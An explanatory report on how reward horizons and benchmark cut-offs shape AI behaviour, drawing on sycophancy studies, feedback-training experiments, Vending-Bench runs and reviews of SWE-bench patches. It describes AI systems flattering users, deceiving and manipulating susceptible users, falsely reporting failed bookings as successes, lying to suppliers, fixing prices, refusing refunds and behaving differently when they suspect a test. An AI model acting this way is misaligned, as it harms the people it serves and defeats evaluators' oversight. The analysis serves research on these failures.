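Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of its launch checks measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly" off. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and usage patterns with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it. The trial had much the same weakness as the simulations of the liver score, because OpenAI judged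 the system partly by the measure it was built to maximise.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight. OpenAI thus attributed the problem to the time horizon, but its later post gives reasons to blame the measure at least as much. OpenAI describes all its reward signals as ways of rating a response, so the primary signal that had restrained the flattery probably had a short horizon too. OpenAI also discovered the problem in two days, without needing to observe long-term effects on users. A test that checked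 replies for flattery might have caught it before release.

### Rating a purchase after it arrives

One way to separate the two explanations is to ask the same person the same question before and after the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a shopping chatbot in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

In the simulated shop, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer scored 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought a product that failed her main requirement. Otherwise, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. A language model played the customers and rated the service.

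When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from the end of the chat, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' true scores fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim, for example, that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. The researchers then trained another version on ratings that customers gave after seeing a language model's simulation of what happened after the purchase. With this version, satisfaction and true scores rose together.

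The simulation doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. The chatbot can influence an immediate rating by lying, because that rating depends on what the customer believes after the chat. A hindsight rating depends on an outcome simulated without using the chat, so a false claim about the television can't improve the simulated television. Errors in the simulation add noise or bias, but the chatbot gains nothing by deceiving the customer about those errors.

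Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
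| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The horizon clearly matters here. With the same people, chats and rating scale, moving the rating to after the outcome turns a near tie into a lead of more than a full point. The later rating is better because the customer has learned the outcome, not because time has passed. An immediate rating would have served her just as well if the shop had shown her the resolution at the end of the chat.

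The hindsight ratings in the study could also miss bad advice, because people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. A chatbot that talked someone out of a good television would not have been marked down for it, so training on such ratings could make a chatbot too cautious. To avoid that, the developer would have to show customers what they missed as well as what they got.

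### Harms that a later rating would miss

People often discover a bad purchase by regretting it, but they don't often discover a false belief that way. Sharma and three colleagues (two of the four work at Anthropic) used an automated tool to look for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could leave users with distorted beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Distorted beliefs were the most common problem, and the severe form appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the potentially harmful ones got a thumbs-up more often than average.

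When there were signs of actual harm, the ratings varied with the kind of harm. Users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted gave far fewer thumbs-up than average, while users who had come to believe something false gave more than average. Most people who acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed still believed it. They might give an even higher rating if asked again a year later, so catching this harm requires someone to check the belief against the facts.

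These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into harmful replies, picking the reply the model scored highest, out of up to 32, did not much change how common harmful replies were. That is a better result than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it is weak protection.

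A warm chatbot's advantage in user ratings can shrink with use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk every weekday for four weeks with versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points, and at the same rate of decline it would have vanished after about a dozen more conversations. People never rated the warm versions as more helpful, and after a month their emotional and social health was no better.

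An immediate rating therefore exaggerates the appeal of warmth, and averaging ratings over a month would partly correct this. But a longer horizon would make the problem worse if the developer measured how much people wanted to come back. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About one more person in every 23 showed this pattern with a warm version than with a cold one.

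Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found less evidence that people tire of agreement. For three weeks, their American participants discussed personal problems every other day with an agreeable, a neutral or a challenging chatbot. They rated the agreeable one more helpful throughout, and increasingly felt that it understood them. A developer relying on these ratings would therefore have chosen the agreeable chatbot even after waiting three weeks.

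The researchers found a drawback only when they asked about something other than the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, users of the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory, but asking users to rate the chatbot would not reveal it, however long the researchers waited to ask.

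Training on user ratings can also harm people other than the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. People rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more, but anyone they had deceived had no say in the ratings.

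### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

An average rating can hide serious harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained a small model, which its developer had trained to behave safely, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model played a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model soon learned to encourage them.

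The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users susceptible and had the rest reward good advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from clues in their background, encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change. The objective still rewarded the model for pleasing each user at the moment of rating, which meant giving dangerous advice to the few who rewarded encouragement.

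Williams and colleagues give four reasons why users give bad feedback. Some users are short-sighted, some want validation, some can't see what the chatbot has done, and some deliberately reward bad behaviour. In another of their settings, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking failed without the user seeing the error. The chatbot learned to claim success, which earned a good rating at the time. If users had given their ratings on the day of travel, they would have known the claim was false. A later rating would not have helped much with a user who wanted approval for his drug use and still wanted it a month later.

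Extending the horizon slightly can make the advice worse. In a third setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a pleasant experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but the problem is familiar. A horizon that includes the pleasure of smoking but not the later illness can lead to more harm than one that includes neither.

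Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful encouragement. When another model was used to remove bad conversations from the data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

All these users were simulated, and the researchers chose what the users would reward. The experiments therefore show what a chatbot can learn from bad feedback, but they don't measure how many real users give such feedback. The researchers also tried rewards over as many as ten steps and did not find more harmful behaviour than with one or two. However, the training was too unstable to show whether longer horizons are safer or whether they give a system more incentive to change its users.

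### Rewarding the whole conversation

A more modest change is to reward each reply for how the rest of the conversation goes. If a request is vague, the reply that looks best may be a complete answer based on a guess, while the more useful reply is a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, define the reward as

Reward for a reply = average of R over simulated continuations of the conversation

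R scores the whole conversation by adding success at the user's task to a language model's rating of how engaging the exchange was, then subtracting a penalty for the amount of text. Another language model plays the user, who has a goal but doesn't state it fully. The simulation covers only the next few turns to limit computation.

In one example, the user wanted code to split a text file into words. The ordinary model assumed it should also convert everything to lower case and delete common words, and its final code was wrong. The model with the longer horizon first asked what the user preferred and got the code right.

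To isolate the effect of the time horizon, Wu and colleagues trained models to help edit documents, using rewards that covered only the current reply or also the next one, two or three turns. Training with the longer horizons led to better documents with less text to read, even when the rewards had the same components. The researchers then asked 201 people to write something with one of three assistants. People who used the model trained with a longer horizon were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time than those who used the original model.

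Users who know exactly what they want do worse under this objective. On a separate set of questions, the conversation-trained model failed to answer 28 per cent of the clear ones directly, compared with 10 per cent for the original. It did better on the ambiguous ones, asking for clarification on 53 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the original. If failing to clarify an ambiguous question is as bad as failing to answer a clear one directly, the conversation-trained model does better overall only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous.

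The horizon still ends with the conversation. Ann's chatbot might now ask what she hopes her email will achieve, but its reward would not depend on what happened at work the next week.

### Collecting feedback weeks later

Real outcomes are much harder to collect than ratings. A user can give a thumbs-up in a second, but few will answer a survey a month later, and those who do may be the ones who still like the product. The developer may also have updated the model by then. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so an outcome that took six months to appear would usually be the result of a version two or three updates old.

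It is also hard to know which reply caused an outcome. Someone who has twenty conversations of ten replies each in a month receives 200 replies and provides perhaps one well-being score, which also depends on their job, health and family. Differences between chatbots are small by comparison. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional topics for a month ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse in emotional health than people who discussed politics. A simple comparison needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small, though measuring everyone's health beforehand reduces the number.

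Cause and effect are even harder to separate without an experiment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of social chatbots over time and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But people who are already withdrawing from others may be more likely to keep using a companion chatbot.

Later feedback also requires more data about users. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they usually couldn't tell whether someone had acted on Claude's advice. To find out, a company would have to link conversations over months and ask about the user's purchases, health or friendships. Ann might reasonably prefer a chatbot trained on immediate ratings to one whose maker collects this information about her.

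Developers can avoid some of these problems by using outcomes to choose between models instead of to train them. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they had their planners search over a short horizon but judged the results over a long one. A company could train several models on immediate ratings, test each for a month with users who consent, and release the one whose users did best. It would need one result per model and wouldn't have to trace that result to any single reply.

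Some laboratories now run trials of this kind, at least as research. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. They measured how close people felt to the chatbot, how far they relied on its suggestions, how much they disclosed and whether they regretted disclosing it. People's feelings of closeness and their opinions of the chatbot's competence and usefulness changed mainly with repeated use, and much less with whether it had personal information about them. A one-conversation test would have missed those changes, though five days is also too short to reveal most kinds of dependence.

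OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode mostly by changing what it measured. In May 2025 it committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when users seemed to like the model. These tests examine replies as the model writes them, so they are quick and need no data about what happens to users later. They can detect flattery but can't show whether a model that passes leaves people lonelier.

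### The present user's wishes

Giving weight to Ann's later interests can mean refusing what she wants now. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly saying that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. These adults had tried the alternatives, so a company that gave them a different chatbot for their own good would be acting paternalistically.

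The objection is weak when applied to hindsight ratings. The customer who wanted an 8K television still judges the service by her own standards, but she now knows what she bought. No one who asks for a ticket wants to be told that a failed booking succeeded. The corrected ratings therefore reflect users' wishes better than the original ones did.

The charge of paternalism is much stronger when a developer replaces the user's judgement with a measure of well-being. Someone whose mother has just died may want comfort tonight and no balanced perspective, and a small average effect on other people's social satisfaction is a poor reason to deny her that. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's can disempower them even if it means well. The models that Williams and colleagues trained illustrate the danger. When made to write out their reasoning, they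 almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

A person's later judgment isn't always better either. She may regret a sensible risk because she was unlucky, or be grateful for advice that left her with a false belief. A developer who trains on later approval has to decide which reactions to trust.

Professional ethics offers a partial model. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes the legal duties of doctors, lawyers and trustees, who must act with loyalty and care in the best interests of the people they serve. The law imposes these duties where the expert has power over the person being served and no contract could spell out everything the expert should do. Both conditions often hold when someone asks a chatbot about her marriage. But a doctor must also obtain informed consent, and can't force treatment on a competent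 adult on the grounds that she will be glad of it later. Benthall and Shekman list transparency about objectives among the duties that scholars have proposed for AI assistants.

A chatbot could follow the same approach by being strict about facts and flexible about tone. It would tell Ann that she could lose the job over her email, even if she would rather not hear it, and then help her write it if she still wanted to. Users could also choose in advance how blunt they want it to be, and OpenAI has promised a choice of personalities. That respects Ann's wishes more than a single default does, although the setting she picks when calm may not be the one she wants when she is angry. If she is in danger of harming herself, however, Sharma and colleagues argue that her immediate safety should come before her autonomy, and the short horizon is the right one in such an emergency.

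## Agent benchmarks that score one end point

Companies now give AI agents jobs that take days or months. Researchers compare agents on such jobs with benchmarks, standard tests in which every agent gets the same task. Many benchmarks have a cut-off horizon, a single moment at which they score the result, for example by checking the agent's bank balance on a set date or running tests on its finished code. If an agent cheats a customer who never comes back, or leaves code that nobody else can follow, much of the harm may come after that moment.

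### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores an AI agent on its bank balance after it has run a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It finds suppliers online, orders stock by email, fills the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds.

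Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built the benchmark to measure whether a model can stay coherent through a very long job. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the best models work as steadily at the end as at the start. That coherence is an ability, like METR's task-length horizon. The agent's objective comes from its instructions, which state that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year and that unrealised profits don't count. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were also instructed to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

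The table combines scores from the benchmark's leaderboard with newer ones from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last column includes behaviour in Vending-Bench Arena. In this version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
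|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, fixed prices, paid almost no refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented rival quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |
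| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Misled suppliers, avoided refunds, fixed prices |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, refunded every customer |

According to Claude World, a fan site, Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had in fact bought from other suppliers, and the lie got it a 40 per cent discount. Opus 5.5 took the prices it had really paid, multiplied them by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Futurism reports that in the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers.

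### What a refund is worth

At the end of the year, Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" among its successes and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars. Whether a one-year horizon encourages this depends on how much money a refund would bring in later.

Suppose a refund for a faulty snack costs the agent $3.50. A customer who gets it keeps using the machine and brings in $0.50 of profit a week, while one who doesn't never returns. With w weeks left, paying the refund changes the final balance by

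0.50 × w − 3.50

At the start of the year, with 52 weeks left, the agent gains $22.50 by paying a refund. With seven weeks left it breaks even, and after that it loses money. An agent that cares only about its final balance should therefore pay refunds for the first 45 weeks and refuse them for the last seven.

If complaints arrive evenly through the year, the cut-off gives the agent a reason to refuse about 13 per cent of them. Opus 4.7 received hundreds of requests and paid none. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 across six Arena games. On these assumptions, the horizon can't explain most of the refusals.

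It could explain more if refunds rarely won customers back. If only one refund in four works, the agent needs 28 weeks to recover the cost. If only one in ten works, it needs 70 weeks, so no refund recovers its cost in a one-year run. In a two-year run, refunds made in the first 34 weeks would, so extending the horizon would help the customers who complained early.

But the simulator may not model returning customers. The factors that Andon Labs lists as affecting sales don't include how the agent treated earlier customers. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled part of how the simulator works from a paper about the benchmark: each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a number for how strongly sales respond to price. If the treatment of earlier customers doesn't affect sales, a refund is a pure loss on every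 day of the year. A ten-year run would then only produce ten times as many refused refunds, because the objective leaves out the customers however long the run lasts.

A customer is owed $3.50 for a faulty snack whether she buys it in the first week or the last. Andon Labs could account for this by subtracting unpaid valid refunds from the final balance, without extending the simulation. Paying and refusing would then cost the same, and a small extra penalty for refusing would make paying the better choice even on the last day.

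### Price-fixing and the last round

Price-fixing is harder to attribute to a short horizon, because a longer horizon makes it easier to sustain. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an Arena contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a fine or disqualification. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to TechFeed.

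Economists analyse agreements like this as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again. Suppose there are only two machines and customers buy 40 bottles a day from whichever is cheaper, dividing equally if the prices match. Each seller's daily profit then depends on what both do:

- If both keep to $2.15, each sells 20 bottles and makes R = $13.
- If one cuts to $2.14, it sells all 40 and makes T = $25.60, while the other makes nothing.
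- If they fall into a price war and both charge $1.65, each makes P = $3.

These letters are the usual ones for the reward for cooperating, the temptation to cheat and the punishment. Let δ be the weight of tomorrow's profit relative to today's, which is the discount factor γ multiplied by the chance that there will be a tomorrow. A seller that keeps to the agreement forever earns R/(1 − δ). One that cheats today and faces a price war from tomorrow earns T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping to the agreement is at least as good when

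δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 12.60/22.60 ≈ 0.56

In an open-ended business, δ per day is close to 1, so two patient sellers can easily sustain the agreement. Their customers then pay 50 cents more per bottle than they would in a price war, which adds up to $20 a day. These customers would be better off if the sellers were myopic.

A known last day undermines the agreement. No day follows day 365, so δ is zero and cheating earns $25.60 instead of $13. Each seller can work out that the other will cheat that day whatever happens before, so neither loses anything on day 365 by cheating on day 364. The same reasoning then applies to day 363, and so on back to the first day. Perfectly rational sellers who each expected the other to be perfectly rational would therefore never keep to the agreement.

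Real players seldom reason back that far. In experiments that Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published in 1986, students playing ten-round games mostly learned to cooperate until shortly before the end, and they stopped earlier as they gained experience. David Kreps and colleagues had shown in 1982 that even a small chance of facing a player who always returns cooperation can make it worth cooperating for most of the game. These findings would suggest that a cartel in the Arena lasts for much of the year and collapses near the end. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, although the one-year limit was, if anything, a reason not to.

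Sol's price cut doesn't fit the last-round effect, because Sol made it as soon as the others had agreed. Whether cheating is profitable can depend as much on how hard rivals retaliate as on how long the game lasts. In the two-machine example, cheating gains $12.60 on the first day. If a price war follows, it costs the cheater $10 a day in lost profit and wipes out the gain by the second day after the cut, so cheating would be very short-sighted for an agent with months left to run. But if the other seller only matches the new price, as Opus did, each makes $12.80 a day instead of $13. The cheater then loses only 20 cents a day, and its gain takes 63 days to disappear.

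The same condition applies to honest dealing with suppliers. An agent that lies about a rival's prices risks losing a useful supplier, and it has less to lose as the end approaches. If the cut-off caused the lies, they should become more common late in the year. Yet Opus 5.5 invented prices on day 6 of one run and day 200 of another, and Grok 4.7 did so on day 303. These few examples show that a model can lie long before its last deals, but Andon Labs selected them, so they don't show how often models lied at each stage. If a supplier never checks a claim, an agent can benefit from lying at any horizon.

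### The same year, different conduct

Models with the same horizon behaved very differently, which is the best evidence against the horizon as a complete explanation. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and still made more money than Opus 4.7 when the two competed in the Arena, though it took part in price cartels in some games. GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance in the table and never lied. Its successor in the table, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, lied to suppliers and earned about $1,100 less.

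Misconduct also does not seem to explain the difference between high and low scores. Opus 4.6 saved hundreds of dollars on refunds but finished about $7,500 behind Astra. Andon Labs attributes high scores to steady work and good purchase prices, which an agent can get by bargaining honestly or finding a better supplier. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had stopped lying and seeking power over competitors but earned much less than its predecessors. It sent about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 to fraudulent suppliers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and often left the machine nearly empty. Its low score is therefore better evidence of poor judgement than of honesty reducing profits.

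The horizon could still affect each model's conduct, because a year-long objective may lead one model to misbehave and not another. Testing this would require running the same model for one year, for two years and with no announced end date, then comparing how often it gives refunds and how often it lies. Existing one-year runs would also provide some evidence if researchers compared how the model handled refund requests with different numbers of weeks left.

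The wording of the benchmark's instructions could also explain misconduct at any horizon. An agent told to do whatever it takes, and to care only about its balance, could reasonably conclude that the company doesn't want it to pay refunds. According to a profile titled *Andon Labs*, the company also threatened, in its instructions for Arena games with Claude Mythos Preview, to shut down underperforming agents after the year. The benchmark is only weakly comparable to a board game such as Diplomacy, though some people make the comparison, because Diplomacy players have all agreed to a game in which good players lie, and the benchmark's instructions don't present lying as part of the game. Running the same year with an instruction to deal honestly would show how much the wording matters.

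Penalties are also missing. In the Arena contest that Sol won, agents could report one another to management, but management only acknowledged each report, said it might or might not act, and never intervened. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it thought collusion was risky and probably against the rules, and Andon Labs suspected that it behaved better because it feared punishment. If so, a believable fine would protect customers more easily than a longer horizon would. A seller that gains $12.60 by breaking an agreement, or $3.50 by refusing a refund, would stop if it expected to lose more than that right away.

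An agent's behavior may also depend on whether it believes the customers exist. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as something that could pass for "market stabilization". For an agent that dismisses people as simulated, the last day makes no difference, because nobody's interests count on earlier days either.

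Awareness of being tested can also improve behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which the model could cheat by taking an obvious shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. On Vending-Bench 2, Fable 5.2 suspected that supplier bankruptcies were traps and that complaints were test questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it came twelfth. Good or bad conduct in a simulated shop is therefore an uncertain guide to what a model would do in a real one.

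### Ranking a business after 77 hours

Andon Labs has since run a contest with real money and customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. After 77 hours, all fifteen had lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra won with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

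A cut-off this early favours businesses that do very little. Suppose an agent spends $200 on advertising, which brings in customers worth $10 of profit a day. After 77 hours the business has earned back about $32, so its score is a loss of $168, though it would recover the full cost after twenty days. An agent that spent nothing would win the contest, even though the advertised business would be ahead after a month. Sales counted for little in the results listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Exhibit Volume had no sales and lost $18, while Same Day Funeral Programs served two customers and lost $503.

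Astra's caution may still have been right. Many new businesses never recover their advertising costs, and an owner with $1,000 would rather lose $89 than all of it. After three days, the contest's results look the same whether an agent wisely decided not to spend or failed to find customers.

The rules protected customers better than the vending simulation did. The agents had to offer easy refunds and deliver products within 24 hours, so most buyers could find out what they had bought, and complain about it, before the contest ended. The short horizon mattered less for them than for the owner, since a new business usually takes months to benefit its owner.

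### Patches that pass the tests

Coding benchmarks have a less obvious end point. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent gets a problem that somebody reported in an open-source project and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. If the patch passes automated tests, the agent has solved the task, and nobody has to use or maintain its code. The benchmark uses 500 such problems from 12 projects to measure whether a model can fix real faults.

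In a real project, maintainers review each patch before they merge it into the main code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in their normal work. The patches came from five models and covered 95 problems, and most had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

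The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches. Since all of these had been accepted before, METR counted 68 per cent as a full score, so a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34 per cent would score 50. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

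METR also found much weaker evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard, by about 10 percentage points a year. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was so uncertain that it could easily have been zero.

These results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, while a human developer would usually revise a patch after comments. The maintainers also reviewed old problems without their usual automated checks. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and more recent models may do better. A benchmark score is still a poor guide to finished work, though. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real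 work?*, tested six models in November 2026 on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

Of the maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches, only poor code quality clearly involves the time horizon. Code that is too long or ignores a project's conventions can work perfectly for the person who asked for it, while the people who have to change it later lose time. Maintainers also rejected patches that didn't properly fix the reported problem or that broke something else in the project. Those faults were already there when the tests passed, so better tests could have caught them without measuring later outcomes.

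The mix of faults varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed only slightly more reviews than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a larger share of its failures were due to code quality alone. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality, and GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. A benchmark that only runs tests would miss much of this difference, which matters for long-lived projects.

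The maintainers used what they knew about maintaining the project to predict whether the code would cause trouble, so they didn't have to wait and see. A reviewer's opinion today can substitute for observing years of maintenance, but only to the extent that the reviewer can predict how those years will go.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR had maintainers review some failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found wrongly rejected patches for only one of them, which suggests that the problem is uncommon in the three projects it studied. Still, a test can fail to measure good service for reasons that have nothing to do with time.

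### The next change to the same code

Suppose Ann needs a bug fixed today. A quick patch gets her the fix an hour sooner than a careful one, but it makes every later change to that part of the code 15 minutes slower. After four changes, the other developers have lost the hour Ann saved, and after twenty they have lost five hours. Both patches pass the tests, so the benchmark gives them the same score, and Ann may well prefer the quick one.

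The delays add up faster if every change is a quick patch, because developers have to work around all the earlier patches each time they add one. Ten patches initially save ten hours but cause 45 delays of 15 minutes each, or just over 11 hours in total. Twenty save 20 hours but cause 47.5 hours of delays. A test that starts each task from a fresh copy of the project would count all twenty patches as successes.

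Making agents change the same codebase repeatedly is a better test of this, because an agent then has to work with code it wrote earlier. But the series also ends, which weakens the reason for care in the later changes. In a series of ten changes, the extra hour for a careful patch saves time overall only if more than four changes follow, so an agent trying to save time has a reason to be careful in the first five and none in the rest. If the score still depends only on tests, the agent has even less reason to be careful, because messy code will lower its score only when it causes a later test to fail. A benchmark could hide the number of changes from the agent, or have a maintainer review the code at the end.

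A longer horizon isn't always better here either. If Ann needs a script to rename some files once and will then delete it, an hour spent on careful code is wasted. Future maintainers may also be fewer than today's, or need less help. METR notes that standards for open-source code may change as AI agents write and review more of it. If an agent can read a long, repetitive file without losing 15 minutes, Ann has less reason to wait for a shorter one.

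### When a fixed end point is fair

A fixed end makes agents easy to compare and limits the cost of testing them. One simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so running every model for ten years would be expensive. One year is probably enough to measure whether a model stays coherent, because a model that forgets its suppliers or leaves its machine empty will lose money well before the year ends. The final balance is a fair score for coherence, just as passing tests is reasonable evidence that an agent can find and repair a fault.

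The score becomes a problem when someone uses it to choose an agent for a job that continues. Near the end of the simulated year, the best plan is to stop buying stock and empty the machine, because unsold drinks add nothing to the score. The owner of a real machine would have to refill it the next morning. But the owner of a stall at a week-long festival wants to run down her stock by the last night, and a score that rewarded leftover stock would serve her worse.

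If the business will continue after the test, a benchmark can include the value of what the agent leaves behind. It could count unsold drinks at their purchase price and subtract money owed to customers and suppliers. These corrections are simple and don't require a ten-year forecast, but the designer has to decide which debts count. Ordinary accounts don't show the money lost by a deceived supplier or a customer who paid a cartel's price.

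A benchmark could also hide the end date by giving each simulated day a 1 in 365 chance of being the last, so that the agent could always expect about another year. In the example where every refund keeps a customer, paying one would be worth about $22.50 on any day, and the seven-week period of refusals would disappear. But scores would be harder to compare, because about 8 per cent of runs would end within a month and 5 per cent would last more than three years. The change would also help cartels. δ would be about 0.997 every day, far above the 0.56 that the two water sellers need to collude, so the customers who gained their refunds could pay $2.15 a bottle instead of $1.65.

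## Whether trained agents adopt the horizon of their objective

A trained agent's choices can reflect a different horizon from the one in its objective. Suppose a developer trains an agent with γ = 0.95. The objective favours Ann's 10 units at step 1 over Ben's 15 at step 20, but the agent might help Ben anyway. We could measure the horizon in its choices by offering it 10 units for Ann now or 15 for Ben later, and lengthening Ben's delay until it switches to Ann. A switch at about 8 steps would imply a γ of about 0.95, and a switch at about 40 would imply about 0.99.

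The revealed horizon can be shorter than the objective's if the agent never learned that an early action leads to a late benefit, or never tried that action. It can be longer if the developer also selects among agents by their later results, or if a language model has picked up habits of long-term planning from human text, such as saving for retirement. Training doesn't necessarily correct either mismatch, because it changes behaviour only where that behaviour loses reward. For example, if the quickest benefit in every training task was also the best in the long run, patient and impatient agents would have earned the same reward.

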